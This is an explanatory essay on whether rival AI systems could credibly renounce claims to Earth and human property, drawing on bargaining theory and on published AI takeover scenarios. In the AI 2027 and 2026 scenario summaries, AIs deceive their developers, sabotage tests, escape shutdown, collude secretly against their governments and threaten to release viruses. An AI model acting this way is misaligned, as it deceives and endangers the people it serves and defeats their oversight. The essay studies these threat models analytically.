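# Whether rival AI systems could credibly renounce claims to Earth and human holdings

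## What the promise would be and what would make it believable

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect that the most powerful AI systems will spread into space and leave Earth, and what people own, to humans. Others propose that humans bargain for this outcome. Both groups usually have in mind several systems with different goals, each stronger than humanity but none able to dictate to the rest. These rival systems might lose less by dividing space among themselves than by fighting over it, and their settlement could include a rule that none of them takes Earth. Renouncing Earth and human holdings would mean promising not to take or claim them. The holdings would include land, goods, company shares, money and legal claims, wherever they are.

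Nothing like this exists at the end of 2026. AI systems do act as agents, and *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that one sets prices and hires staff at a shop in San Francisco. But none holds territory or legally owns property. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a Delaware bill under which a company could hold property at an AI agent's direction, but the bill was still a draft in November.

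There also may not be several rivals. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, ask whether the future will belong to one superintelligence (a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) or to many. In their simplest model, the first system able to attack wins outright if it can prepare its attack before the second system, which starts later, can build a defence. They argue provisionally that this condition will probably hold. So they recommend working towards a future with several rivals more than they predict one.

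They recommend it because they think humans would be safer. Suppose that one new system in ten shares humanity's values and the rest are misaligned, with goals other than those their makers intended. If a single system wins, there is a one-in-ten chance that it shares humanity's values. In a large population of systems, about a tenth would speak for humans, and humans might also join coalitions, as small states do. They weigh this against the danger that humans die as bystanders in a long war between AIs. They mostly leave aside the further difficulty that a coalition protects its weakest member only if the strong members keep their word.

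### Indifference, promise and guarantee

People who say that AIs would "leave us Earth" can mean different things. An AI might leave Earth alone because it does not want it, which involves no promise and lasts only as long as Earth is not worth the trouble of taking. Or the AIs might promise one another to stay away, each giving up Earth on condition that the others do. Humans would gain from that agreement but may have no say in it. Or the AIs might make the promise to humans, who would then be a party to the agreement and would have to consent to any change.

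A guarantee is a further promise, made by an outside power, to act against whoever breaks the agreement. With humans weaker than every AI, the guarantor would presumably have to be another AI, and its promise would be open to the same doubts as the one it backs.

AIs might leave Earth alone because they have little use for it, because they have agreed with one another to do so, or because they feel an obligation to humans. These motives would look alike at first. How the AIs acted once they had more use for Earth would show which one was holding them back. Decades of leaving Earth alone would therefore be weak evidence of a commitment if Earth had been of little use to them during that time.

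### Why a bargain that both sides prefer can fail

The most developed account of when rivals can trust a promise comes from political science research on why wars happen. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states fight when war is destructive and some division of the disputed goods must therefore exist that would leave both sides better off. He finds two good explanations. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and has reason to misrepresent it. The second is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it.

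He illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk to himself, but prefers mutual peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can bind himself to peace. Repeated dealings do not help either, because a man who trusts wrongly is killed and cannot retaliate.

The version that matters most here concerns shifting power. Suppose humanity and an AI system dispute resources worth 100, and a war between them would destroy 20. At equal strength, each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so fighting is worth 40 to each. They agree on 50 each and promise to keep to that split. Some years later, the AI would have a 90% chance of winning a war. Fighting is now worth 72 to the AI and 8 to humanity, while the promise still gives the AI only 50. The AI can attack, or it can threaten to attack and demand more. Humanity does better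 to accept any share above 8 than to fight, and the AI will not settle for less than 72, so humanity's share falls from 50 to somewhere between 8 and 28, possibly without any violence.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treats this as a limit on what a rising side can credibly offer. Beyond what it hands over immediately, it can credibly promise at most the total minus what it will later be able to secure by force. In the example, that is 100 − 72, or 28, so the other 22 of the promised 50 was not credible even if the AI offered it sincerely.

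Humanity could see all this in advance. Fighting at the outset was worth 40, and the best it can hope for afterwards is 28. If it cares mainly about the long run, it does better to attack early, even though both sides preferred the even split to a war. Powell's condition for patient rivals is that the declining side attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the resources that war destroys. Here Δ is 0.4 and d is 0.2, so the left side is 0.32 and the condition holds. With the same d, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points before an early attack pays. The promise gives way sooner than that. Once the AI's chance of winning passes 62.5 per cent, fighting is worth more to it than its agreed 50. Between 62.5 and 75 per cent, then, the AI has reason to break the promise and humanity has no reason to have fought over it.

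Fearon draws two points from his own version of this model that carry over to AIs. The declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, which may be a perfectly orderly one. And nobody in the model is deceiving anybody: each side knows exactly what the other wants. Before the First World War, Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in order to avert an attack by Germany and Austria. Fearon judges such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". A stronger Russia could have pushed harder, Austria would have had to put up with it, and so Russia would have pushed, whatever its leaders had intended earlier. If the same holds for AI systems, then establishing that an AI means its promise today settles rather little. (An AI whose makers had built it to value keeping its word for its own sake would be another matter,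 since Fearon's states have no such preference.)

Some bargains also shift power between the parties. In 1939 Stalin wanted a few small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A settlement in which AIs take space and humans keep Earth poses a somewhat similar problem. AIs would use the energy and materials beyond Earth to grow, so giving them space in return for renouncing Earth may also make it easier for them to break that promise.

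Such concessions need not end in war. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that the sides never fight if power changes smoothly as territory changes hands. The stronger side makes a series of demands, each of which leaves the other exactly indifferent between conceding and fighting. War requires a jump in power, and in Powell's modified model the jump must be fairly large. This is much less reassuring for people who want to keep what they own than for two states worried about war, because peace still involves giving up more and more.

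A partial remedy in the same literature is for a rising state to limit its new strength or hand some of it over, which can sometimes leave it better off. Fearon reads the old European practice of "compensation" as an example, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too so that they had less reason to attack. The equivalent for an AI would be to accept a cap on its own growth.

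### War between AIs and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this work to AI. He concludes that there is a significant chance of war if AI systems have goals that conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. His argument is partly about information, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two sides may read the same evidence differently, and partly about commitment.

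He argues that power shifts are nearly inevitable, because more data and computing power yield predictable improvement, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly improve AI systems. The sudden jumps worry him most. He also identifies two disputes in which the bargain itself would shift power. An AI granted even a limited right to improve itself would gain some power, and an AI that accepted an off-switch would lose some. This makes it hard for either side to offer a compromise.

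His other commitment problem concerns limits on how a war is fought. Suppose each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does, while a side that holds back alone gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. Each side then does best to hold back only if it expects the other to do the same. Rivals form such expectations around what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, lines that everyone recognises without discussion, such as a shoreline or the non-use of gas. Goldstein worries that AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory of their own, so humans could not retaliate in kind if AIs broke a limit. Data centres also stand inside human cities, which makes it hard to attack one without hitting the other.

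On this part of his argument, Earth looks like a better focal point for a promise that AIs make to each other than for one they make to humans. A planet surrounded by empty space has a very conspicuous boundary. That boundary is also symmetrical between two AIs based elsewhere, because either could land on Earth and either could answer the other's landing with its own. Humans could do nothing comparable in space, so the boundary is not symmetrical between them and AIs. Human holdings off Earth, and shares and debts anywhere, have no such clear boundary.

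Based on his diagnosis, Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities, creating a physical state for AIs (he suggests Antarctica) so that there is a border to respect, and encouraging trade, which makes peace worth more to both sides.

He says explicitly that the analysis applies only up to roughly human-level power. He writes that strategic models have no application to "humans who step on ant-hills", because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap widens. If the AI in the earlier example has a 98 per cent chance of winning and war still destroys 20, fighting is worth 78.4 to it, so it would let humans hold up to 21.6 rather than go to war. If war against such a weak opponent destroys only 1, the share it would tolerate drops to about 3.

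Most accounts of AIs leaving Earth put humanity in a position where neither what humans could win by fighting nor the damage they could do would protect much of what they own. But a war with another AI might still destroy or use up a lot of an AI's resources. This is the main reason to think that a renunciation among rivals could hold where a promise by a single dominant system would not.

### Four questions to ask of any renunciation

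Whether an AI keeps its promise to renounce Earth depends on how much it must give up when the sacrifice is greatest. If it gives up nothing, it will keep the promise, but it would have left Earth alone anyway. An AI may sacrifice little by renouncing Earth while asteroids are plentiful, but much more once rivals have claimed everything else. If the sacrifice grows larger than what the AI gains by avoiding a fight, that is enough to end the agreement, even if everyone can see the breach coming.

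Threats deter only breaches that somebody would detect in time to respond. An AI fleet in orbit would be hard to miss, but a slow transfer of company shares or farmland through sales, loans and changes in law might not look like a breach until it was nearly complete. The growth in power that comes before a breach may also be hidden, if Goldstein is right about how hard AI capabilities are to measure.

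No higher authority could punish an AI that broke the promise, and humans in this situation could not do it themselves. Another AI might, but guarding Earth would take a lot of resources. Powell shows that even when power is not shifting, a side may prefer war if deterring its rival forever would drain more of its resources than trying to eliminate it. He quotes President Eisenhower worrying in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Unlike the United States, which was defending itself, an AI guarding Earth would be using its resources year after year to protect others, and would need some reason of its own to continue.

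The credibility of a renunciation depends partly on whether the people it protects are parties to it or only beneficiaries. A renunciation can pass the tests of cost, detection and punishment and still fail this one. If two AIs have promised only each other to leave Earth alone, they can release each other from the promise at humans' expense, and neither will have broken an agreement that the other could punish. If humans are parties, the AIs need their consent to be released, but that consent matters only if someone will act on a refusal. Without a guarantor, humans with a veto would be in the same bargaining position as humanity in the example after the shift, when it could expect 8 from refusing.

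## The prediction that AIs would leave because space offers more

The simplest reason to expect AIs to leave Earth alone is that they would find somewhere better, in which case nobody needs to promise anything. Ugo Bardi, an Italian chemist, puts this argument in ecological terms in *The Limits to AIs* (2026), an essay he wrote with the AI model Claude. He starts from a 1934 experiment in which the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of Paramecium, a single-celled organism, in one flask with one food supply, and one species died out. Species that depend on the same scarce resource in the same place cannot coexist for long. Bardi thinks AIs and humans will compete for land, because AIs will want it for solar panels and people need it for crops. In the extreme case, panels would cover the planet and nothing living would survive.

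Bardi's way out relies on an analogy with the treeline. Trees shade out grass where both grow well, but high on a mountain trees can't grow and grass can. Similarly, solar panels do best in deserts, where few people have ever lived, and badly in wet tropical forest, under monsoon cloud and beyond about 60 degrees of latitude. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of ice-free land is bad for panels and decent for people. Space is better for panels than any desert, because a panel at Earth's distance from the Sun receives 1,360 watts per square metre with no nights or clouds, while the best sites on the ground average about 200. Bardi puts the practical advantage at ten to fifteen times. AIs would still need minerals, but the Moon, Mars and the asteroids have them, and lifting material off Earth takes a lot of energy.

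The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar prediction in the 1980s and 1990s. He expected intelligent machines to take over the work of the human economy and their descendants to leave for space, where they would have more room to grow.

In Bardi's scenario, humans lose some of what they now own, including land in the Sahara, mines and satellites. AIs may keep some land near the equator, and they mine whatever ore is left. Humans live in the temperate and polar regions, in smaller numbers and with simpler technology. They recycle metal from the ruins of the present civilisation and never expand into space.

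The treeline is also a weaker barrier for panels than for trees. Trees cannot live above it, but a panel in Norway still produces some electricity, though less than one in the Sahara. Bardi acknowledges this but argues that AIs short of minerals would put their panels where each one yields the most. That would keep them off less sunny land only while minerals stayed scarce, and he expects other bodies in the solar system to hold vast supplies.

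The argument from interest has a stronger form than the one he gives. The Sun puts out about two billion times as much energy as Earth intercepts, so an AI economy that keeps growing must eventually move most of its activity off the planet. Taking Earth would also have drawbacks. A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* points out that people fight hard against anyone who wants to take them apart for their atoms, and that an AI known to prey on others would worry other AIs. Other matter would serve nearly as well as human bodies. If the gain from taking Earth is tiny, even modest drawbacks could outweigh it.

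### A small cost and no reason to pay it

That essay is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote it in 2024 against a cruder version of the argument, popular among supporters of rapid AI development, which held that superintelligences would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. His answer, in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, begins with a calculation. Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell, a layer of collectors that catches practically all of its light. To keep Earth lit, the AI would have to leave a gap. Earth is a disc of radius R at distance d from the Sun, so its share of the sunlight is

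πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)².

With R at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, this comes to about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compares it to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 out of his $170 billion. Arnault could pay without noticing, but he still would not send the money to a stranger who asked.

Several readers objected that Arnault does give to charity. One put the total at around $100 million, a far larger fraction of his wealth than the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. But he gives it to causes he has chosen. Yudkowsky claims only that wealth makes a payment easy without supplying a motive for it. This seems right as a reply to an argument that relies on size alone.

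People who expect humans to be able to buy the sunlight instead often appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, the more productive country saves one hour of labour in 26 by trading and the less productive one saves five in 50. The calculation compares trading with not trading, and both countries go on existing in either case. An AI could also take the sunlight and use it itself. Trade protects Earth only if humans can turn a given amount of sunlight into something the AI values more than what it could make with the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. Similarly, horses could still work after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of feeding them.

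All this assumes that some AI wants the whole output of the Sun. Yudkowsky defends that assumption partly on commercial grounds. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would call that a failure and build another. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares also argue that some desires have no limit. A diver wants only so much oxygen, but a person who also wants to improve the world can always use more resources. An AI with a thousand goals would want everything if just one of them were open-ended. Even an AI that only wanted a certain car to be red could keep spending energy to make surer of the colour and to protect the car from being repainted.

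The assumption is easier to satisfy with several AIs, because only one of them has to fit it. The others might be content with a few power stations each, but Earth would still go dark unless they stopped the one that wanted more.

### What sparing Earth would have to include

The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion is the share of the Sun's light that collectors would give up by leaving a gap that follows Earth around the Sun. Keeping that gap open takes continual work. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit it faster than Earth does (once every 88 days at Mercury's distance), so each one has to turn edge-on or move aside whenever it is about to pass between the Sun and Earth. If rival AIs own different parts of the shell, all of them have to keep doing this for as long as humans want daylight.

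The alternative is to leave a fixed ring clear along the whole of Earth's orbit. A ring as wide as Earth takes up

(2πd × 2R) / 4πd² = R / d

of the shell, which is about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. That is some 94,000 times the cost of the moving gap. Arnault's $77 becomes $7.2 million. In return, the rule is much simpler to state and to police, because any collector inside the ring is a breach, whatever its owner says about its timing. AIs that trusted one another would choose the gap. AIs that did not might have to pay for the ring, and the cost of sparing Earth therefore depends partly on how well they can check each other.

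Both figures treat the Sun as a point, which works only for a shell close to Earth's orbit. Seen from Earth, the Sun is a disc half a degree wide. To keep the whole disc visible through a shell at Mercury's distance, the hole would need a radius of about 430,000 kilometres, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of that shell's area, and the corresponding ring would take up 0.7 per cent. More collectors further out could catch most of the light that came through and missed Earth. This would reduce the loss towards the smaller figures but would require building a second layer.

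A gap in the shell that let sunlight reach Earth would not be enough to keep the planet habitable. Nearly all the energy the shell catches ends up as heat that it has to radiate away. If the shell sits inside Earth's orbit and radiates evenly in all directions, Earth receives about as much energy from it in infrared as it now receives from the Sun. With no gap, that infrared might keep the planet from freezing, though plants could not live on infrared. With a gap, Earth gets both the sunlight and the infrared, roughly double its present supply, and a simple energy balance gives a warming of around 50°C. Even a partial swarm that caught 1 per cent of the Sun's light would add about 3.4 watts per square metre to Earth's surface on average, close to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. AIs could avoid this by pointing their radiators away from Earth, but that would constrain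 the design of the entire shell.

*On Eating the Sun* discusses the Sun as raw material. Building and running computers takes matter and energy, and the Sun holds almost all of what is available within four light-years. An AI that began to dismantle it could leave Earth's surface alone, and even light the planet artificially, while still changing Earth's orbit. If the Sun slowly lost half its mass, Earth would drift out to twice its present distance.

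Orbits near Earth matter too. Bardi expects his AIs to live in a vast ring of satellites that pass over the poles, which would leave the ground to humans but fill the sky above it. A promise not to take Earth would permit this if "Earth" meant only the planet's surface. To protect the people living there, the AIs would have to give up some of the sunlight, control where their waste heat goes, leave certain orbits clear and keep the Sun near its present mass. Most of these restrictions apply to places where no humans live and AIs would gain the most from building.

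### Earth is worth most at the start

So far, what an AI would give up by sparing Earth has been measured as a share of a finished shell. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, is more concerned with the period before the shell exists. He considers the suggestion that an AI would ignore Earth's small stock of energy and mine asteroids instead, and answers that it can do both. The living world is worth using if it contains more energy than it takes to extract, and he thinks it plainly does. He estimates from memory that burning a square metre of it releases about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight delivers in a day. That is a small amount, but it comes early, and an AI that starts sooner can reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

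Location matters more than fuel here. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call Earth "ground zero". Even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would begin with existing mines, factories and power stations, which are all on Earth, and the most direct way to reach the rest of what it wanted would be to use the planet up. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* similarly argues that, for rival nations, the value of economic power on Earth lies in the head start it gives towards owning a swarm of collectors around the Sun, because no economy on Earth could compete with such a swarm.

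*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an attempt to estimate how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized power, estimates that keeping Earth liveable would delay an AI by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. AIs that coordinate would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. An AI racing a rival could lose much more. Suppose two AIs of equal size each double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to avoid wrecking Earth's climate. It will then remain half the size of the other, and if the two later divide space in proportion to their size, it will get a third instead of a half. If both pause, each still gets half.

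Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Soares, thinks war between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. A lead of a few days doesn't benefit AI systems as a group, but it can decide which of them gets most of the resources. Soares disagrees because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly and any fight over resources to be short.

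Rivalry could make a mutual promise to renounce Earth worth keeping, but it also makes Earth harder to give up. The two AIs in the example would lose very little if they both paused, but each would gain by being the first to break a promise to pause, which creates an acute commitment problem. An AI would probably give up much less by renouncing Earth after it had left and built an industrial base on the Moon or Mercury than by doing so while its factories were still on Earth.

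Humans would be strongest relative to AIs during the same early period, which gives them something to bargain with but also gives an AI a motive to attack. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that an AI would find it easier to kill them than to watch them forever. A commenter on his post replies that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with what human bodies already use. That may be true, but people guarded this way would lose at least one thing they now own, the freedom to decide what to build with their computers.

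### Whether slight care would cover the price

Christiano mainly objects to the assumption that AIs would be wholly indifferent to humans. He guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. With so little to gain, a very weak preference either way would decide whether it killed them. He reckons that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and human societies spend more than that on preserving landscapes and on honouring gods that most people do not believe in. He argues that AIs trained by humans will probably also have messy preferences, and that such a mind could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it in many ways. He adds that AIs might spare humans as part of a bargain with others, such as distant civilisations that care what happens to people. He put the chance that an AI takeover involves billions of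 deaths at about 50 per cent, and took Soares to be arguing for something closer to 99 per cent.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* breaks a similar judgement into parts. It gives an 85 per cent chance that AIs which have taken over are at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive, and a 20 per cent chance that slight motivation isn't enough, because the AIs are impatient, are locked in a race, or never get round to such a minor priority. After some adjustments, it estimates that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity in about a quarter of cases. When it adds deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want people dead, it estimates that about half of the people now alive would die on average. These numbers are guesses, but they show where the disagreement lies, since Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the 85 per cent figure.

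A commenter on the *Notes* objects that caring slightly about humans does not imply spending a small percentage of resources on them. If sparing Earth means giving up a billionth of all resources, and those resources span billions of galaxies, the AI would be giving up about one galaxy. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the shopping budget on apples. In the same way, an AI that could always use another galaxy, and liked humans only faintly, would choose the galaxy over Earth every time. The reply is that "slight" referred to a share from the outset, meaning that an AI that cares slightly is one that would give up a billionth of its resources, and that even people who try to maximise the total good would mostly refuse to kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

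The conclusion follows from that definition, but the definition assumes most of what needs to be shown. It is still unclear whether training gives an AI preferences to which it devotes a share of whatever it owns, or preferences with a fixed value, which matter less to it as it gets richer. An AI with fixed-value preferences might protect Earth faithfully while it had one solar system and stop once it had a million.

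Keeping people alive would also take far fewer resources than leaving them Earth. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so 800 gigawatts would sustain everyone, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the planet. According to the *Notes*, an AI with only a faint motive to spare people might boil the oceans and keep them in shelters, or scan their brains and run them as software for perhaps a trillionth of its resources. If it cares so little that the resources required affect its choice, it has reason to choose one of these options over leaving people the planet. The argument that AIs would care slightly about people is therefore better evidence that some humans would survive than that they would keep what they own.

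Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they would get even that. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that one small preference would interact with all the others. Just as people who love nature might still remove its parasites, an AI that liked humans might alter them. It might also grant anyone's wish, including a wish for humanity's destruction. Yudkowsky and Soares think that making an AI care in the right way, even a little, is nearly as hard as giving it good goals in general. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they call it overwhelmingly more likely that the AI kills everyone. Christiano finds this confidence hard to justify given how little anyone knows about the psychology of advanced AI. He seems to have the stronger argument on whether an AI would care at all, but their point about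 the form such care would take is harder to answer.

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay raised a different objection, that humans are not asking for a gift. One compares humanity to the founder of a company that earned $77 a year. Arnault seized the company and built it up until it earned $170 billion a year, and the founder asks him to keep paying the $77 so that the founder does not starve. Most people would find that request far more sympathetic than a stranger's letter, and the commenter expects the real Arnault would agree to it. Another commenter imagines the AI replying that earlier AI models and the people who invented fire could also claim to have made it possible, and that humans did not set Africa aside for the remaining wild apes. Humans made national parks, mostly on land that nobody much wanted, whereas Earth would be the most valuable land there is during the early period.

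Prior possession doesn't matter to an agent that cares only about how much it ends up with. It could matter to AIs that had picked up something like respect for other people's boundaries, or that were subject to property law. It could also matter between rivals that cared nothing for humans. One commenter suggests that an AI which expects to meet other powerful AIs would spare its makers, because doing so takes few resources and signals that it does not betray those who have helped it. Another objects that humans in this position cannot retaliate, so betraying them reveals little about how an AI would treat an equal. A third commenter, under Soares's post, observes that several AIs could agree to divide the universe between them and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

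## Two scenarios in which AIs divide space and give up Earth

The most explicit accounts of such a negotiation come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group around Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence, with two endings. The group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes some of the assumptions and reaches a rather similar deal by a different route.

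Each scenario is a step-by-step account of what its writers thought would happen, so a deal that holds in the story shows only that informed people could imagine one holding. It isn't evidence that a real deal would hold. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also stress that they are forecasting and do not endorse much of what their characters do. They think the ending that contains the deal makes optimistic assumptions about how easily people could give an AI the goals they want.

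### The treaty behind the treaty

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is deceiving them, and the story splits. In the more hopeful branch, called the slowdown ending, the company shuts Agent-4 down and returns to a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. By April 2028 this has led to Safer-4, a superintelligence that has the goals its makers intended. DeepCent's model, DeepCent-2, is also superintelligent, but it is somewhat weaker and has about a fifth as much computing power. It is also misaligned, though the Chinese government believes it is aligned.

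The two governments try to reach a deal themselves and fail. In December 2027 their diplomats consider a pause in AI development, a joint project and an international regulator. Neither country wants to appear to give in, and neither is convinced that the available checks would catch the other cheating. By June 2028 the Americans suspect that DeepCent-2 is misaligned. They offer to prove it if China gives them access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. China takes this for a trick and instead runs a set of American-designed tests at home, which DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans reply that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests.

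In July DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 without telling anyone in China. It admits, in deniable terms, that it doesn't care about China and wants to pursue research tasks for ever and colonise the stars for their resources. Safer-4 answers that it is loyal to its American masters and means to help them and their allies settle the universe. Neither needs to threaten the other explicitly, because both countries are building robot armies and China has already hinted at war. Safer-4's side is stronger, so it gets most of the resources in space. DeepCent-2 gets the rest and lets Safer-4 do more or less what it likes with Earth. If Safer-4 wants to overthrow the Chinese government, DeepCent-2 will agree in return for a few per cent more of space.

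The division of space probably explains why DeepCent-2 gives up Earth for so little in 2028, when every factory it could use is still there. Earth is valuable early on because it gives a head start in the race for everything else, and two AIs that have fixed their shares in advance are no longer racing. DeepCent-2's renunciation of Earth is therefore only as firm as the agreement about space, because it would have a reason to want Earth if it came to doubt that it would receive its share.

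The two AIs do not trust each other, so they jointly design a third, an enforcer called Consensus-1. Its overriding goal is to uphold their treaty, and they intend that no later order or retraining will change that. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries begin replacing their existing chips with them. Each side's inspectors watch the other's replacement, and the two sides keep pace so that they finish at about the same time. Once the new chips are a large majority in both countries, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat its own computers. Neither side needs to find every old chip. Each country's new systems would have a duty to search for hidden data centres on their own territory.

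An appendix explains why backing out halfway would be dangerous. Suppose each side has replaced 30 per cent of its chips when one of them breaks the treaty. It must then fight that 30 per cent of its own infrastructure and all of its rival's. Between equals, that is 70 against 130. But the American side has about five times the computing power of the Chinese side. If military strength simply followed computing power, then with a fraction r of the chips replaced in both countries the Americans would have

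5(1 − r) against 1 + 5r,

and they would stay ahead until r reached 40 per cent. DeepCent-2 would be relying on their good faith until then, and in the story the replacement takes several months. Replacing the most important chips first, which the authors mention, would shorten the exposure.

Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House. DeepCent-2 tells its government only about a peace treaty, which gives both countries nearly everything they publicly want. The treaty is a decoy, and the machinery China helps install to enforce it also enforces the AIs' private agreement. A footnote suggests that answering questions under an AI-built lie detector would probably not have helped the Americans convince China that its AI was lying, since China would distrust an American detector and DeepCent-2 could rig a Chinese one.

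Around 2030 pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress them. Drones then assist a bloodless coup, and elections follow. Other countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control. Then people start to settle the solar system.

### A three-way split under threat

In a note to the AI Futures Project's later scenario, Kokotajlo admits that this ending is flawed because Agent-4 lets people switch it off without a fight. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 fights. That scenario also gives OpenBrain two close American competitors, which merge into Elaris Labs. Elaris Labs' model, Elara-3, is close enough to what its makers wanted that people can rely on it.

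Agent-4 expects its makers to catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. In China it joins forces with DeepCent's misaligned model, here called Deep-2. To stop each other from cheating, the two mix hundreds of thousands of their copies in one organisation that neither could run alone. The US government orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, but Agent-4 has already escaped to other computers. It publishes its own weights and offers itself to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept, including Russia, India and Brazil. In those countries it gains control of much of the military technology, by invitation or by hacking, and it works with terrorist groups to make dangerous viruses.

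Even so, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. Their position is getting worse, since the United States has more chips and Elara-3 will soon be well ahead of them. Like Fearon's declining state, they expect to do better in a fight now than in one later. On 4 December 2027 Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably can't provoke a world war and contact Elara-3.

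Deep-2 and Agent-4 threaten to use everything they have, including the viruses, if they cannot get a deal. In return for peace, they offer to leave Earth to Elara-3 and split the rest of the universe with it. The three agree that Deep-2 will get 50 per cent of space, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 will get 25 per cent each. Elara-3 will look after its share on behalf of the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

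The two misaligned AIs get 75 per cent of space, far more than their strength alone would win them. They have a 10 per cent chance of winning a war, so fighting one is worth at most about 10 per cent of space to them. Because a war on Earth would destroy hardly any of the universe's resources, they could expect little more than that in the kind of bargaining Powell describes. The author explains the difference by Elara-3's aversion to the death and destruction of war and its preference for a certain, smaller share over the risk of losing everything. In effect, Elara-3 gives up the other 65 percentage points to protect the people it serves and to be certain of its share. An AI that wants nothing from Earth but could devastate it has a very strong bargaining position against one that cares about the people there.

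Kokotajlo is less sure that the Americans would make concessions. He writes that they might have kept racing and won everything, or that there might have been a third world war. He finds the pattern of upheaval followed by a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in his group's role-playing exercises.

Elara-3's promise is the hardest to believe in this deal. It is the rising power, and once superintelligent it could easily dispose of the other two and recover three-quarters of the universe for the people it serves. Its loyalty to humans would be a reason to do so. The author writes that the best policy for an AI in such a partnership is to cooperate while that benefits it and to defect once it can seize power alone. Agent-4 and Deep-2 had kept cooperating by making sure that neither could seize power without the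 other. They and Elara-3 don't depend on each other in this way, so all three agree to build Consensus-1.

The difficulty is the time this takes. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough of the special chips will take nearly a year. Until then the parties rely on cruder checks:

- They shut down roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new model on them.
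- Inspectors from several countries sit in the data centres that stay open.
- Intelligence agencies search for undeclared chips and hope to have kept them below 5 per cent of the total.
- The United States carries out mass surveillance to make sure that Agent-4 is not adding to its stock of viruses.

An appendix to *AI 2027* estimates how much a side could gain by cheating in the meantime. A hidden cluster with 5 per cent of the former computing power would do research about 5 per cent as fast, which over a year amounts to about 18 days of progress at the old pace. OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals at the start of the 2026 scenario was only a month, so a gain of 18 days would matter, but it might be tolerable once. Over many years the advantage would go to whichever side was better at hiding chips. The shutdown also harms the economy. It is possible only because the companies had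 been using just 13 per cent of their computing power to serve customers, and they still have to ration access and withdraw their most expensive models. Some people fear a complete economic collapse.

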